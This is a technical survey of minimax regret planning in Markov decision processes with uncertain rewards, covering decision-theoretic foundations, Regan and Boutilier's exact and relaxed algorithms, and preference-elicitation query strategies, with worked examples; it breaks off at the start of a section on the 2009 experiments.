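# Minimax regret in Markov decision processes with uncertain rewards: preference elicitation, safe policy improvement and the limits of exact methods

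## Planning when the reward function is not known (to 2006)

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options without reliable probabilities for the possible circumstances. For each option, the chooser finds the largest possible loss compared with the best option in the same circumstances, then picks the option whose largest loss is smallest. In automated planning, the rule has been used mainly when the planner knows how its actions change the world but only partly knows how much its user values the results. From 2009, computer scientists used it both to pick a course of action in this situation and to decide which question to ask the user next. Related work, starting in 2016, measures loss against a policy already in use, so that a replacement never does worse.

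### Markov decision processes

The usual model for planning of this sort is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the process is in some state s, the planner takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the process moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. An initial distribution α gives the probability of starting in each state. A policy tells the planner what to do in each state: a deterministic policy fixes one action, a randomised policy fixes a probability for each action. The value of a deterministic policy π from state s satisfies

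V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the states s′ that may come next. The equation adds the reward received now to the discounted average value of what follows.

Work on uncertain rewards relies on a second way of writing value. For a given policy, let f(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the planner takes action a in state s. These numbers are called the policy's occupancy frequencies, or visitation frequencies in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009). The policy's value from the starting distribution is the dot product r·f, the sum of each reward multiplied by its frequency.

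For example, suppose a process starts in state A, moves to state B after one step whatever the planner does, and stays there, with γ = 0.9. The discounted frequency of A is 1, and that of B is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. A reward of 1 in B therefore adds nine times as much to the total value as a reward of 1 in A, and an error in B's reward changes that value nine times as much as an equal error in A's.

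For any possible f, the total frequency of each state equals its starting probability plus γ times the flow into it from all states and actions. These conditions are linear equations, and any nonnegative f that satisfies them belongs to some policy, which the planner can recover by dividing each f(s, a) by the total frequency of s. Finding the best policy for a known reward function is then a linear program that maximises r·f subject to the flow equations. The dynamics appear only in the equations and the user's preferences only in r, so a planner can consider different reward functions without changing the equations.

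### Why rewards are harder to specify than dynamics

A planner can estimate transition probabilities by watching the system run, and in many applications they vary little between users. Rewards differ from user to user and can't be learned this way, so someone has to specify them. Regan and Boutilier call the observable reward of the reinforcement learning literature a "convenient fiction" outside settings with simple, objective measures of performance.

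Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why this is difficult. First, people can usually tell which of two outcomes they prefer, but decision analysts have long found that they struggle to say by how much, and a reward function consists of those amounts. Second, there can be many rewards to specify. A model with 90 states and 10 actions has 900 state–action pairs, each with its own reward unless the modeller can assume some structure that relates them. Third, people confuse immediate reward with long-run value, a problem specific to sequential decisions. In the example above, a user might rate state A highly because it leads to B. If the planner uses that rating as the reward for A, it counts the benefit of B twice.

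Partial information about a user's preferences rules out some reward functions. A domain expert may give upper and lower limits for each reward, the user may answer questions, or the planner may infer limits from the user's past behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the behaviour was close to optimal). The reward functions that remain form the feasible reward set, written 𝓡 here, and an MDP whose reward function could be any member of 𝓡 is an imprecise-reward MDP. When the information takes the form of linear inequalities, 𝓡 is a polytope (a many-dimensional solid with flat faces), and the algorithms generally assume that it is bounded.

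### Regret and maximin

Different reward functions in 𝓡 usually favour different policies, so the planner needs some way of ranking policies across the whole set. Minimax regret comes in three stages:

- The regret of a policy f under a reward function r is R(f, r) = max over g of (r·g − r·f), where g ranges over all policies. It is the amount by which f falls short of the best policy for that particular r.
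- The max regret of f is the largest value of R(f, r) over all r in 𝓡.
- The minimax regret of 𝓡 is the smallest max regret that any policy achieves, and the rule is to choose a policy that achieves it.

Minimax regret can be described as a game in which the planner picks f and an adversary then picks the reward function in 𝓡 that maximises the regret of f. This reward function and its optimal policy are together called the witness. If the chosen policy has max regret δ, no other policy can have a value more than δ higher, whatever the user's true rewards in 𝓡. A Bayesian planner, who maximises expected value under a probability distribution over 𝓡, has no such guarantee.

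Most earlier work on imprecise MDPs used maximin instead, which ranks a policy by its worst-case value and so chooses f to maximise the minimum of r·f over 𝓡. *Econometrics For Decision Making*, discussed below, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) both warn against confusing the two rules, as people often do. Minimax regret measures how bad an outcome is relative to the best achievable in the same circumstances. If every reward function in 𝓡 allowed the same best value, regret would be that constant minus the policy's value, and the rules would agree. Otherwise maximin gives great weight to reward functions under which every policy does badly, although the choice of policy may hardly matter there.

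In online learning, especially the study of bandits (repeated choices among options with unknown average payoffs), regret means the total shortfall that a learner accumulates over many rounds while it finds out which option is best. The learner gets feedback from its own choices, and the question is how slowly the total grows. Regret in the sense used here compares two policies under one fixed reward function, with no rounds and no learning by acting. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces the bandit literature on worst-case regret back to the same proposal by the statistician Leonard Savage from which minimax regret comes.

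### Two actions, one unknown number

Consider an MDP with a single decision between two actions. One gives a reward of 4, the other gives a reward of r, and both end the process. The planner knows only that r lies between 0 and 10.

A policy here is a probability p of taking the uncertain action. Its occupancy frequencies are 1 − p and p, and its value is 4(1 − p) + pr. If r is above 4, the best policy takes the uncertain action, and the regret is (1 − p)(r − 4), which is largest at r = 10, where it equals 6(1 − p). If r is below 4, the best policy takes the sure action, and the regret is p(4 − r), which is largest at r = 0, where it equals 4p. Raising p lowers the first figure and raises the second, so max regret is smallest where they meet: 6(1 − p) = 4p gives p = 0.6 and a max regret of 2.4. (In larger MDPs nobody can find the mixture by hand, and the planner needs an algorithm.)

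| Policy | Value if r = 0 | Value if r = 10 | Mean value, uniform prior | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure action | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Uncertain action | 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Uncertain action with probability 0.6 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

Maximin selects the first row because every other policy risks ending with less than 4. It would do so even if r could be as high as 1,000, whereas minimax regret would then put probability 0.996 on the uncertain action. The table also shows that minimax regret does worse than maximin when r is 0, giving the user 1.6 on average instead of 4.

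A Bayesian with a uniform prior over r takes the uncertain action, because its mean payoff of 5 exceeds the certain payoff of 4. That choice depends on which quantity the prior is uniform over. A uniform prior over the square root of r expresses ignorance equally well, but it gives r a mean of 3.33, so the planner would take the certain 4. Minimax regret doesn't require a prior, though it does depend on the stated limits of 0 and 10.

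Only a planner who can randomise achieves the max regret of 2.4. One who must pick a single action faces a max regret of 6 for the known action and 4 for the uncertain one, and so takes the uncertain one. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) makes the same comparison in public policy, between a status quo of known value and a proposal whose value is known only within bounds. The lower bound is below the value of the status quo, so maximin keeps the status quo whatever the evidence. Minimax regret gives the same choice as a Bayesian whose expected value for the proposal is the midpoint of its bounds. In the two-action example the midpoint is 5, which exceeds the known action's value of 4, so the uncertain action is chosen.

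### Savage, Milnor and the irrelevant option

Abraham Wald proposed the worst-case rule in 1950. Statisticians call it minimax rather than maximin because they count losses where planners count gains. Savage attacked it a year later as "ultra-pessimistic". He objected that it can lead someone to behave as though in complete ignorance no matter how much relevant experimentation is available (quoted in slides from cemmap, a British research centre for econometrics). *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a rule that ignores the data and never adopts the new treatment is optimal by the maximin standard. Theorists have debated whether minimax regret can have the same problem, but later results collected in that paper suggest that in realistic settings it mostly affects maximin.

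Savage held that minimax regret is not ultra-pessimistic, but he never fully endorsed it. In 1954 he published axioms that lead to maximising expected utility under a subjective probability distribution, which remains the main rival approach. Its supporters say that someone who does not know the probabilities should judge them for themselves.

*Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum by the mathematician John Milnor, compared the candidate rules using axioms, which are simple conditions that one might want any rule to meet. Nature is the opponent in these games but has no stake in the outcome, and each "state of nature" is one way the facts might be. For an imprecise-reward MDP, the states of nature are the feasible reward functions and the options are policies. Besides Wald's and Savage's rules, the usual candidates are Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which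 treats all states of nature as equally likely, and a rule due to Leonid Hurwicz. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) describe Hurwicz's rule as a mixture of the pessimist's and the optimist's strategies, weighted by a coefficient of optimism.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate Milnor's results with slightly different axioms. Maximin and minimax regret both give a complete and consistent ranking of the available options, do not depend on how options and states are labelled, and rank one option above another if it is better in every state. Describing one state of nature as two identical ones does not change either ranking, but it can change the ranking under Laplace's rule, because it gives that state twice the weight.

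Maximin and minimax regret differ on two other conditions. Suppose, in the two-action example, that r is either 0 or 10, and that whenever r is 0 the user receives a bonus of 10. The user gets the bonus whatever the planner does, so it seems to give no reason to change the choice. But the sure action now pays 14 when r is 0 and 4 when r is 10, while the uncertain action pays 10 in both cases, so maximin switches to the uncertain action. Regrets don't change, because the bonus raises each action's payoff and the best achievable payoff by the same amount. Milnor used a condition of this sort, column linearity, to characterise minimax regret. Puppe and Schlag see little intuitive appeal in it and replace it with a standard independence axiom.

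Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option should not change the ranking of the options already there. The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. The two-action example shows the failure if we add a third action that pays 8 − 1.8r, which is 8 when r is 0 and −10 when r is 10. The third action has the largest max regret, 20, so the planner will not choose it. But it raises the benchmark for low values of r, so someone who takes the uncertain action when r is 0 now misses 8 instead of 4. The max regret of the uncertain action rises from 4 to 8 while that of the sure action stays at 6, and a planner who must pick one outright switches from the uncertain action to the sure one. If the planner may randomise, the probability of the uncertain action falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the third action still gets no probability.

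To many theorists this looks like plain inconsistency. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) lists the game theorist Ken Binmore among Chernoff's modern supporters, then gives the economist Charles Manski's 2011 reply. Manski argued that obeying the axiom is not a virtue in itself and that what matters is how much welfare is lost by breaking it. He concluded that the violation is no sound reason to dismiss the rule. Puppe and Schlag's version of the axiom also narrows the objection. Minimax regret satisfies this weaker axiom, under which adding an option leaves the ranking unchanged if some existing option is at least as good in every state of nature, though not necessarily the same option in each state. The third action above fails that test because it is the single best choice when r is small. It is irrelevant only in the sense that the planner does not choose it. It still carries information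 about how much better the user could have done, and the two sides disagree about whether that should count. A planner that uses minimax regret may therefore recommend a policy that depends on actions in the model that the policy never takes.

### Eliciting preferences for a single choice

The two-action example also shows that a planner can avoid some of these disputes by asking the user. If the user says whether r is at least 4, the planner knows the best action and its regret falls to zero, even though r may still lie anywhere in a wide interval. Preference elicitation is the study of how to ask such questions well. Before 2009, it focused mostly on choices that a user makes once, such as which product to buy.

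Applying minimax regret to uncertainty about a person's utility function (the function that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the person wants it) was then new. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, first presented in 2004, note that researchers had long used minimax regret for uncertainty about the world but had only recently applied it to uncertainty about utility functions. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, compared several procedures for reducing minimax regret with as few questions as possible.

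Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) gave the fullest account from the period in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*. They considered products that a buyer configures from many attributes, where some combinations do not exist. One test problem was buying a house described by 20 attributes, with 47,775,744 possible configurations. No one could state a utility for each, so they assumed that total utility is a sum of 29 smaller functions, each of one, two or three attributes. This left 160 numbers, and the system knew only an upper and a lower limit for each. A second problem, car rental, had 26 attributes and about 62 billion configurations.

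Their procedure first computes the product with the smallest max regret. If that regret is below a chosen threshold, the system recommends the product and stops. Otherwise it asks the user whether one of the utility numbers lies above a stated value, tightens the bound on that number according to the answer, and repeats. Since people are better at comparing outcomes than at measuring their utility, the question can take the form of a standard gamble, in which the user chooses between a given outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise.

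The choice of which number to ask about strongly affects how fast regret falls. One strategy always halves the widest remaining interval. With n numbers and an initial total uncertainty of m, it provably reduces regret to ε or less after n log(m/ε) questions, but it asks many questions about features of products that do not exist. The current-solution strategy asks only about numbers that enter into the utility of the recommended product or of its witness, the rival that would make the recommendation look worst. It has no comparable guarantee but did far better in the experiments. In the car-rental problem, averaged over 45 simulated users, it cut minimax regret from about 18% of the optimal utility to under 2% in 80 questions, and to almost nothing within 160. In the house problem, it cut regret from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Each question concerns a single number, so 120 questions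 leave at least 40 of that problem's 160 numbers as vague as they were at the start. This is good evidence that a sound decision often needs only part of a utility function, at least where utilities have this additive structure.

The computation could also be made fast enough to question a user interactively. In the car-rental problem, an exact minimax calculation took 83 seconds per question, but stopping it after five seconds produced questions that were virtually as good.

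These results are relevant to the complaint that minimax regret is too cautious. Boutilier and colleagues reply that the caution matters less when the system can keep asking questions until little regret remains. They accept that Bayesian methods may be entirely appropriate when someone can assign probabilities to the possible utility functions. But they think sensible probabilities are very hard to develop in many cases, while bounds on the utilities are generally much easier to obtain. A recommendation that is good on average also may not satisfy a user for whom it turns out badly. They report that procurement clients wanted a guarantee about how much in savings they might be missing.

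The main weakness of the experiments is that the users were simulated. Each had a randomly drawn utility function and answered every question accurately. Real people make mistakes, and a single wrong answer can remove the true utility function from the feasible set, so that the bound on regret is no longer valid. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015) criticize minimax regret methods for this in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* and prefer a system that tolerates contradictory answers. Boutilier and colleagues themselves called for user studies and more robustness to error.

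## Computing a minimax regret policy exactly (2009)

Boutilier and colleagues had questioned users about houses and cars. A system that questions users about an MDP in the same way has to recompute a minimax regret policy as the answers come in. Regan and Boutilier presented an exact algorithm for this computation, the first part of their solution, at the 2009 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. It breaks the problem into a series of smaller optimisations, all easy except for one kind.

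### From a game to a linear program

Written out in full, the problem is

min over f, max over g and r, of r·g − r·f,

where f is the planner's policy and g is the rival policy, both expressed as occupancy frequencies. Both must be nonnegative and satisfy the flow equations. The reward function r must satisfy Cr ≤ d, a list of linear inequalities that defines the polytope 𝓡.

Regan and Boutilier write the flow equations as γEᵀf + α = 0. The matrix E contains the transition probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the probability that a state leads back to itself. The 1 appears to be a misprint for 1/γ, which Oh and Kim use in the same place in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012). With 1, adding the equations for all the states gives 1 = 0, so no policy could satisfy them.

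A linear programming solver can't handle a minimum of a maximum directly. The standard remedy is to add a variable δ that stands for the max regret:

minimise δ
subject to r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every policy g and every r in 𝓡,
with f satisfying the flow equations.

In each of these constraints, r and g are fixed and only f and δ are unknown, so every constraint is linear. The result is the usual linear program for an MDP with extra constraints for the rivals, but it is difficult to solve because there are infinitely many of those constraints.

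Most of the constraints are redundant. For a given r, the planner needs only the constraint for the best policy under r, because every other rival has a lower value. The planner also needs to consider only the rewards at the corners of 𝓡. For a fixed f, regret is the maximum of linear functions of r, so it is convex, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner.

That leaves a finite number of constraints, but usually far too many to list. If an MDP has 10 states and 5 actions, and each reward has its own upper and lower limit, 𝓡 has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about a million billion. The planner would have to find the best policy for each one.

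### Constraint generation

Regan and Boutilier therefore use constraint generation, in a form that operations researchers call Benders' decomposition. The algorithm keeps a list, Gen, of the pairs of rival policy and reward function that it has found so far, and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the linear program above using only the constraints for the pairs in Gen. This is the master problem. Its solution is a policy f and a value δ, which is the minimax regret against an adversary who may choose only from Gen.
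2. Hold f fixed and search all policies and all of 𝓡 for the pair that maximises r·g − r·f. This is the subproblem. The pair is the witness, and its regret is the true max regret of f.
3. If the two values are equal, stop, because f is optimal. Otherwise, add the witness to Gen and go back to the first step.

The master problem's value is never above the true minimax regret, because an adversary with fewer choices can do no more damage. The subproblem's value is never below it, because the planner could adopt f. Each round therefore gives a lower and an upper bound on the minimax regret. The algorithm must stop if the subproblem always returns a corner of 𝓡 and a deterministic rival, because there are only finitely many such pairs and a constraint already in Gen can't be violated again. It could need all of these pairs in principle, but Regan and Boutilier found that relatively few were enough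 in practice.

The master problem takes little computation to solve. With 10 states and 5 actions, it has 51 variables (50 frequencies and δ), 10 flow equations and one inequality for each witness. That inequality requires the value of f under the witness's reward function to be within δ of the best achievable value. The algorithm needs to store only the reward function and the best value under it, not the rival policy.

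In the two-action example, one action has a reward of 4, the other has an unknown reward r between 0 and 10, and p is the probability of taking the uncertain action. Suppose the algorithm starts from the sure action, so p = 0. Solving the subproblem shows that regret is largest at r = 10, where the rival policy takes the uncertain action and receives 6 more. This adds the constraint 6(1 − p) ≤ δ to the master problem.

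With only that constraint, the planner can reduce δ to 0 by always taking the uncertain action. The subproblem then finds r = 0, where the sure action gives 4 more reward, and adds the constraint 4p ≤ δ. The master problem now has both constraints, and δ is smallest where they meet, at p = 0.6 and δ = 2.4. The subproblem finds no regret above 2.4 for this policy, so the algorithm stops.

| Round | Probability of the uncertain action | Lower bound from the master problem | Witness | Max regret of the policy |
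|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none yet | r = 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | r = 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | r = 0 or r = 10 | 2.4 |

Here 𝓡 has only two corners, and the algorithm visited both. It saves work in larger problems, where it visits a tiny fraction of the corners.

### Finding the witness

Almost all of the computing time goes into the subproblem. With f fixed, r·f is linear in r, but the adversary chooses both r and g, so r·g is a product of two unknowns. Regan and Boutilier note that this makes the subproblem a non-convex quadratic program. It can have several separate peaks, so a method that only climbs uphill may stop at one that is not the highest.

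Even the two-action example has two peaks. When the planner's policy is p = 0.6, the adversary can get a regret of 2.4 either by setting r to 10 and having the rival take the uncertain action, or by setting r to 0 and having the rival take the sure action. Halfway between these choices, r is 5 and the rival takes each action half the time. The rival's value is then 4.5 and the planner's is 4.6, so the regret is −0.1. An adversary at one peak would have to cross this dip to reach the other.

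To get rid of the product, Regan and Boutilier describe the rival by the value of each state instead of by its occupancy frequencies. Let V(s) be the rival's value from state s, and Q(s, a) its value if it takes action a in s and follows its policy afterwards. The rival's total value is then α·V, the average of V over the starting distribution. The subproblem becomes:

maximise α·V − r·f
subject to, for every state s and action a,
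Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)
V(s) ≥ Q(s, a)
V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + (1 − I(s, a)) M(s, a)
with r in 𝓡, each I(s, a) equal to 0 or 1, and exactly one I(s, a) equal to 1 in each state.

The variable I(s, a) is 1 if the rival takes action a in state s. Without these variables, the adversary could raise V without limit, because no constraint would restrict V to rewards that a policy can collect. For the chosen action, the last inequality reduces to V(s) ≤ Q(s, a). Together with V(s) ≥ Q(s, a), this makes V(s) equal to the chosen action's Q-value, so that action must be at least as good as any other.

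For the actions not chosen, a big-M constraint adds a number M(s, a) to the right-hand side that is large enough for the inequality to have no effect. An unnecessarily large M makes such programs slower to solve, so Regan and Boutilier compute a tight one. They find the best value of each state with every reward at its upper limit, then subtract the value of the action with every reward at its lower limit. These two extreme reward functions needn't belong to 𝓡, because they only bound the values that can occur.

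The program is now linear except that I must be 0 or 1, which makes it a mixed-integer program. There is one such variable for every state–action pair, so an MDP with 10 states and 5 actions has 50, which encode 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) deterministic policies. Deterministic rivals are enough, because for any known reward function some deterministic policy is optimal. The planner's own policy can still be randomised.

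In the two-action example, the constraints force r to be at least 4 if the rival takes the uncertain action and at most 4 if it takes the sure one. The solver returns the larger of the two resulting regrets, 6(1 − p) and 4p.

### Why maximin is cheaper

Maximin doesn't have this difficulty, because the planner chooses f and the adversary chooses r, so neither controls both factors of r·f. Finding the worst r for a fixed f is a linear program, and so is finding the best f for a fixed r. Regan and Boutilier computed maximin policies with a variation of McMahan, Gordon and Blum's 2003 double oracle algorithm, which needs only such linear programs. Computing maximin policies took significantly less time than computing minimax regret policies.

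The maximin policy is even simpler to compute when each reward has its own separate limits. Occupancy frequencies are never negative, so every policy has its lowest value when all rewards are at their lower limits. The maximin policy is therefore the optimal policy for an ordinary MDP with those rewards.

### The problem of splitting regret into stages

The usual way to solve an MDP is dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. Researchers had extended it to maximin with uncertain transitions. At each stage, their algorithms find the worst transition probabilities for the current state and then the best action against them.

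Regan and Boutilier doubted that this approach would work for minimax regret. Solving each stage separately would give the adversary too much power, since it could choose a different reward function at each stage although the user has only one. Their linear and mixed-integer programs avoid this problem by using the same r throughout.

For example, suppose the planner faces the two-action choice twice in a row, with the same unknown r both times and no discounting. It must choose one action each time, without randomizing.

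| Choices | Regret if r = 0 | Regret if r = 10 | True max regret | Sum of the worst case at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure action twice | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Uncertain action twice | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| One of each | 4 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Taking each action once is the best policy, with a maximum regret of 6, because one of the two choices is right whatever r is. A stage-by-stage calculation gives this policy a regret of 10, because it sets r to 10 when the planner takes the sure action and to 0 when the planner takes the uncertain one. The planner would then choose the uncertain action twice, which has a maximum regret of 8.

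The same problem can affect maximin when the constraints on 𝓡 link rewards in different states. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, write that the dynamic programming methods for uncertain transitions cannot be extended to imprecise rewards, and that maximin then needs linear programming with constraint generation. Later work found a dynamic programming equation for regret, but *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves only that it gives an upper bound on max regret when the uncertainties at different stages depend on each other. The sum of 10 in the table is such an upper bound, since the true max regret is 6.

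### How fast the exact method runs

Regan and Boutilier tested the algorithm on randomly generated MDPs. From each state, an action could lead to only about log n others, where n is the number of states. The discount factor was 0.95 and the process was equally likely to start in any state. They drew the true rewards from a fixed interval and then placed random upper and lower limits around each one independently. They solved all the programs with CPLEX 11, a commercial solver, on a server with two quad-core processors.

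On 20 MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, the gap between the master problem's value and the subproblem's value shrank very quickly in the early rounds. Stopping early therefore often gives a good policy, and the subproblem will have computed that policy's max regret exactly. The calculation also generally becomes faster as a user's answers shrink 𝓡.

They then kept 5 actions and varied the number of states. Computing time grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and they concluded that the exact method was feasible only for small MDPs. In a later research proposal, Regan put its limit at fewer than 10 states. The method needed few constraints and therefore few rounds, but each round required solving a new mixed-integer program. In their 2010 paper, Regan and Boutilier call this step the major computational bottleneck.

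A better formulation can help, but it can't remove the difficulty, because computing a minimax regret policy is NP-hard, as Xu and Mannor proved in 2009. No algorithm is known, or expected, to solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Researchers are still developing exact methods. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) use a branch-and-bound search to find optimal deterministic policies for a finite list of possible MDPs. The search discards whole groups of policies once it can show that none of them beats the best found so far. They prove that their problem is also NP-hard, even when the planner needs only one policy.

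### The linear relaxation

For larger MDPs, Regan and Boutilier replaced the exact subproblem with an approximation. They reasoned that a system still questioning the user has to identify which rewards matter, and that it can do this almost as well with a policy close to the minimax regret policy as with the exact one.

One approximation alternates between the adversary's two choices, finding the best rival for a fixed reward function and then the reward function that maximizes regret against that rival. Each step is a linear program, but the procedure can stop below the true max regret. In the two-action example with p = 0.5, the true max regret is 3, at r = 10. If the search starts from r = 0, the best rival takes the sure action. The reward that maximizes regret against that rival is again r = 0, so the search stops at a regret of 2.

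The approximation they tested in detail is simpler and performed as well in practice. It lets each I(s, a) be any number between 0 and 1, which turns the mixed-integer program into an ordinary linear program, called the linear relaxation. The rival can then take fractions of actions, and its value can include a fraction of the big-M term.

With p = 0.6 in the two-action example, the relaxed program sets r to 0 and gives the rival a value of 6.25, although no policy can earn more than 4 under that reward function. The apparent regret is therefore 4.65 instead of 2.4. Regan and Boutilier discard the rival's value and keep only the reward function, which belongs to 𝓡. They then solve the ordinary MDP with that reward function, which here gives the correct value of 4 and so the correct regret.

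The regret found this way is real, but it might not be the largest. With p = 0.5, the relaxed program again sets r to 0 and finds a regret of 2, although the regret at r = 10 is 3. The relaxation can therefore underestimate a policy's max regret but can't overestimate it.

With the relaxation, the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy, because it may stop when the relaxation fails to find a witness that exists. The master problem's value is still a valid lower bound on minimax regret, but the algorithm no longer has a valid upper bound. Losing the upper bound is more serious for a user, because that bound guarantees that no other policy could be better by more than a stated amount. A planner could recover it by solving the exact subproblem once for the final policy, if the MDP is small enough.

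In tests on random MDPs of different sizes, averaged over 100 runs, the relaxation's estimate of max regret was close to the exact value, and the relative error did not increase with the number of states. When Regan and Boutilier used the relaxation to generate constraints, the error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%. The tests covered only small MDPs because they required the exact answer for comparison, and errors in single cases could have been much larger than the average. Regan acknowledges in a research proposal that no bound on the error was known.

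The relaxation made much larger problems manageable. Regan and Boutilier applied it to a model with 90 states and 10 actions, in which a system divides computing resources between two servers as demand changes. The exact subproblem would have had 900 binary variables. With the relaxation, each minimax regret calculation took under three seconds, which was fast enough to repeat after every question.

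## Choosing what to ask the user (2009)

In the second part of their solution, Regan and Boutilier used max regret to decide whether to ask the user another question, and the policies used to calculate it to decide which question to ask.

### The elicitation loop

The planner follows the procedure Boutilier and colleagues had used for houses and cars, with policies in place of products. While max regret is above a chosen tolerance, it asks a question, removes from 𝓡 every reward function that contradicts the answer, and computes a new minimax regret policy.

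Minimax regret can't rise after an answer, because each answer leaves the adversary with fewer reward functions to choose from. It reaches zero when one policy is optimal for every reward function left in 𝓡. A designer who wants a provably optimal policy sets the tolerance to zero. Wang and Boutilier also suggest weighing the predicted improvement from another question against the burden of asking it.

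The planner can reuse work from one calculation to the next. In *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues start the calculation after each question with the constraints they have already generated, and typically need to add only a few more. This also works for an MDP if the planner drops any reward function that the user's answer has ruled out.

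### Bound queries

Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, which ask the user whether the reward r(s, a) is at least some number b. Answering yes raises the lower limit on that reward to b, and answering no reduces the upper limit to b.

As with products, the system can put the question as a standard gamble. Suppose the best outcome in the model has a reward of 10 and the worst has a reward of 0. To find out whether r(s, a) is at least 5, the system asks whether the user would rather have the outcome of taking action a in state s for certain, or a coin toss between the best outcome and the worst. If the user prefers the certain outcome, r(s, a) is at least 5. To test a bound of 7, the system offers a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability 0.7 and the worst otherwise. Every question uses the same best and worst outcomes, so all the answers are on one scale.

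The gamble makes the comparison easier, but in an MDP the user still has to value a single step separately from what follows it. A user who counts later consequences as part of the step's value will give a wrong answer even when the gamble is well phrased.

### Two rules for choosing the question

A bound query consists of a state–action pair and the number b. Both of Regan and Boutilier's rules set b at the midpoint of the reward's current interval, so either answer halves the interval. The rules differ in the choice of pair. The width of the interval, Δ(s, a), is the highest value of r(s, a) in 𝓡 minus the lowest.

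- Halve largest gap asks about the pair with the largest Δ(s, a).
- Current solution asks about the pair with the largest value of max{f(s, a) Δ(s, a), g(s, a) Δ(s, a)}, where f holds the occupancy frequencies of the minimax regret policy and g those of the witness's policy.

The formula for regret explains the weights. The regret of f against g is r·g − r·f, which is the sum of r(s, a)(g(s, a) − f(s, a)) over all state-action pairs. If neither policy ever takes action a in state s, both frequencies are zero and r(s, a) drops out of the sum, so learning its exact value from the user would not change the regret of f against g.

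When each reward has separate limits, the effect of an answer is easy to calculate. The adversary sets a reward to its upper limit where g collects it more often than f, and to its lower limit where f collects it more often. The regret against g falls if the answer is no in the first case or yes in the second, by half of Δ(s, a) times the difference between the two frequencies. The opposite answer leaves that regret unchanged. The table shows this calculation for four invented state–action pairs.

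| Pair | Δ | f | g | Score under current solution | Fall in regret against g after the helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detour that neither policy takes | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A stop that only the planner's policy makes | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A place where only the rival policy settles | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| The first step, the same for both policies | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Halve largest gap would query the reward for the detour, which can't affect the comparison. Current solution would query the reward at the place where the rival settles, because each unit of error there counts nine times, even though that interval is the narrowest of the four. The last row shows a flaw in current solution. A reward that both policies collect equally often cancels out of the regret, yet it gets a higher score than the reward at the planner's own stop, where an answer could help. Weighting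 by the difference between f and g would avoid this.

Boutilier and colleagues had proved a guarantee for halve largest gap when applied to products, and added that no way of choosing questions reduces regret faster in the worst case. A similar argument works for MDPs. The frequencies of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), so if no interval is wider than w, the policy that is best with every reward at its upper limit has a max regret of at most w/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and 50 rewards, each with an interval of width 1, this bound starts at 20. Reducing it to 0.2 takes seven questions per reward, 350 in all. With 900 rewards it takes 6,300 questions, more than any user would answer.

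### The two-action example again

In the example with a sure reward of 4 and an uncertain reward r between 0 and 10, the minimax regret policy takes the uncertain action with probability 0.6 and has a maximum regret of 2.4. Only r is unknown, so both rules give the same question: is r at least 5?

If the user answers yes, r lies between 5 and 10. The uncertain action is best throughout this range, so regret falls to 0 and the questioning ends, even though r is known only to within half of the original interval. If the user answers no, r lies between 0 and 5. If p is the probability of taking the uncertain action, the max regret is the larger of 1 − p (at r = 5) and 4p (at r = 0). It is smallest at p = 0.2, where both equal 0.8.

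To reduce the regret further, the planner would next ask whether r is at least 2.5. If the answer is no, the sure action is the right choice, and if it is yes, a regret of 0.6 remains. Each further question either settles the choice or halves an interval that still contains 4. A user whose r is very close to 4 could face many questions, though by then the remaining regret is small. Asking whether r is at least 4 would have settled the choice immediately, so the midpoint is convenient but not always the best value to ask about.

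### The 2009 experiments

Regan and Boutilier simulated the user. They gave each test problem a true reward function that was hidden from the planner, and the simulated user answered every query consistently with it.

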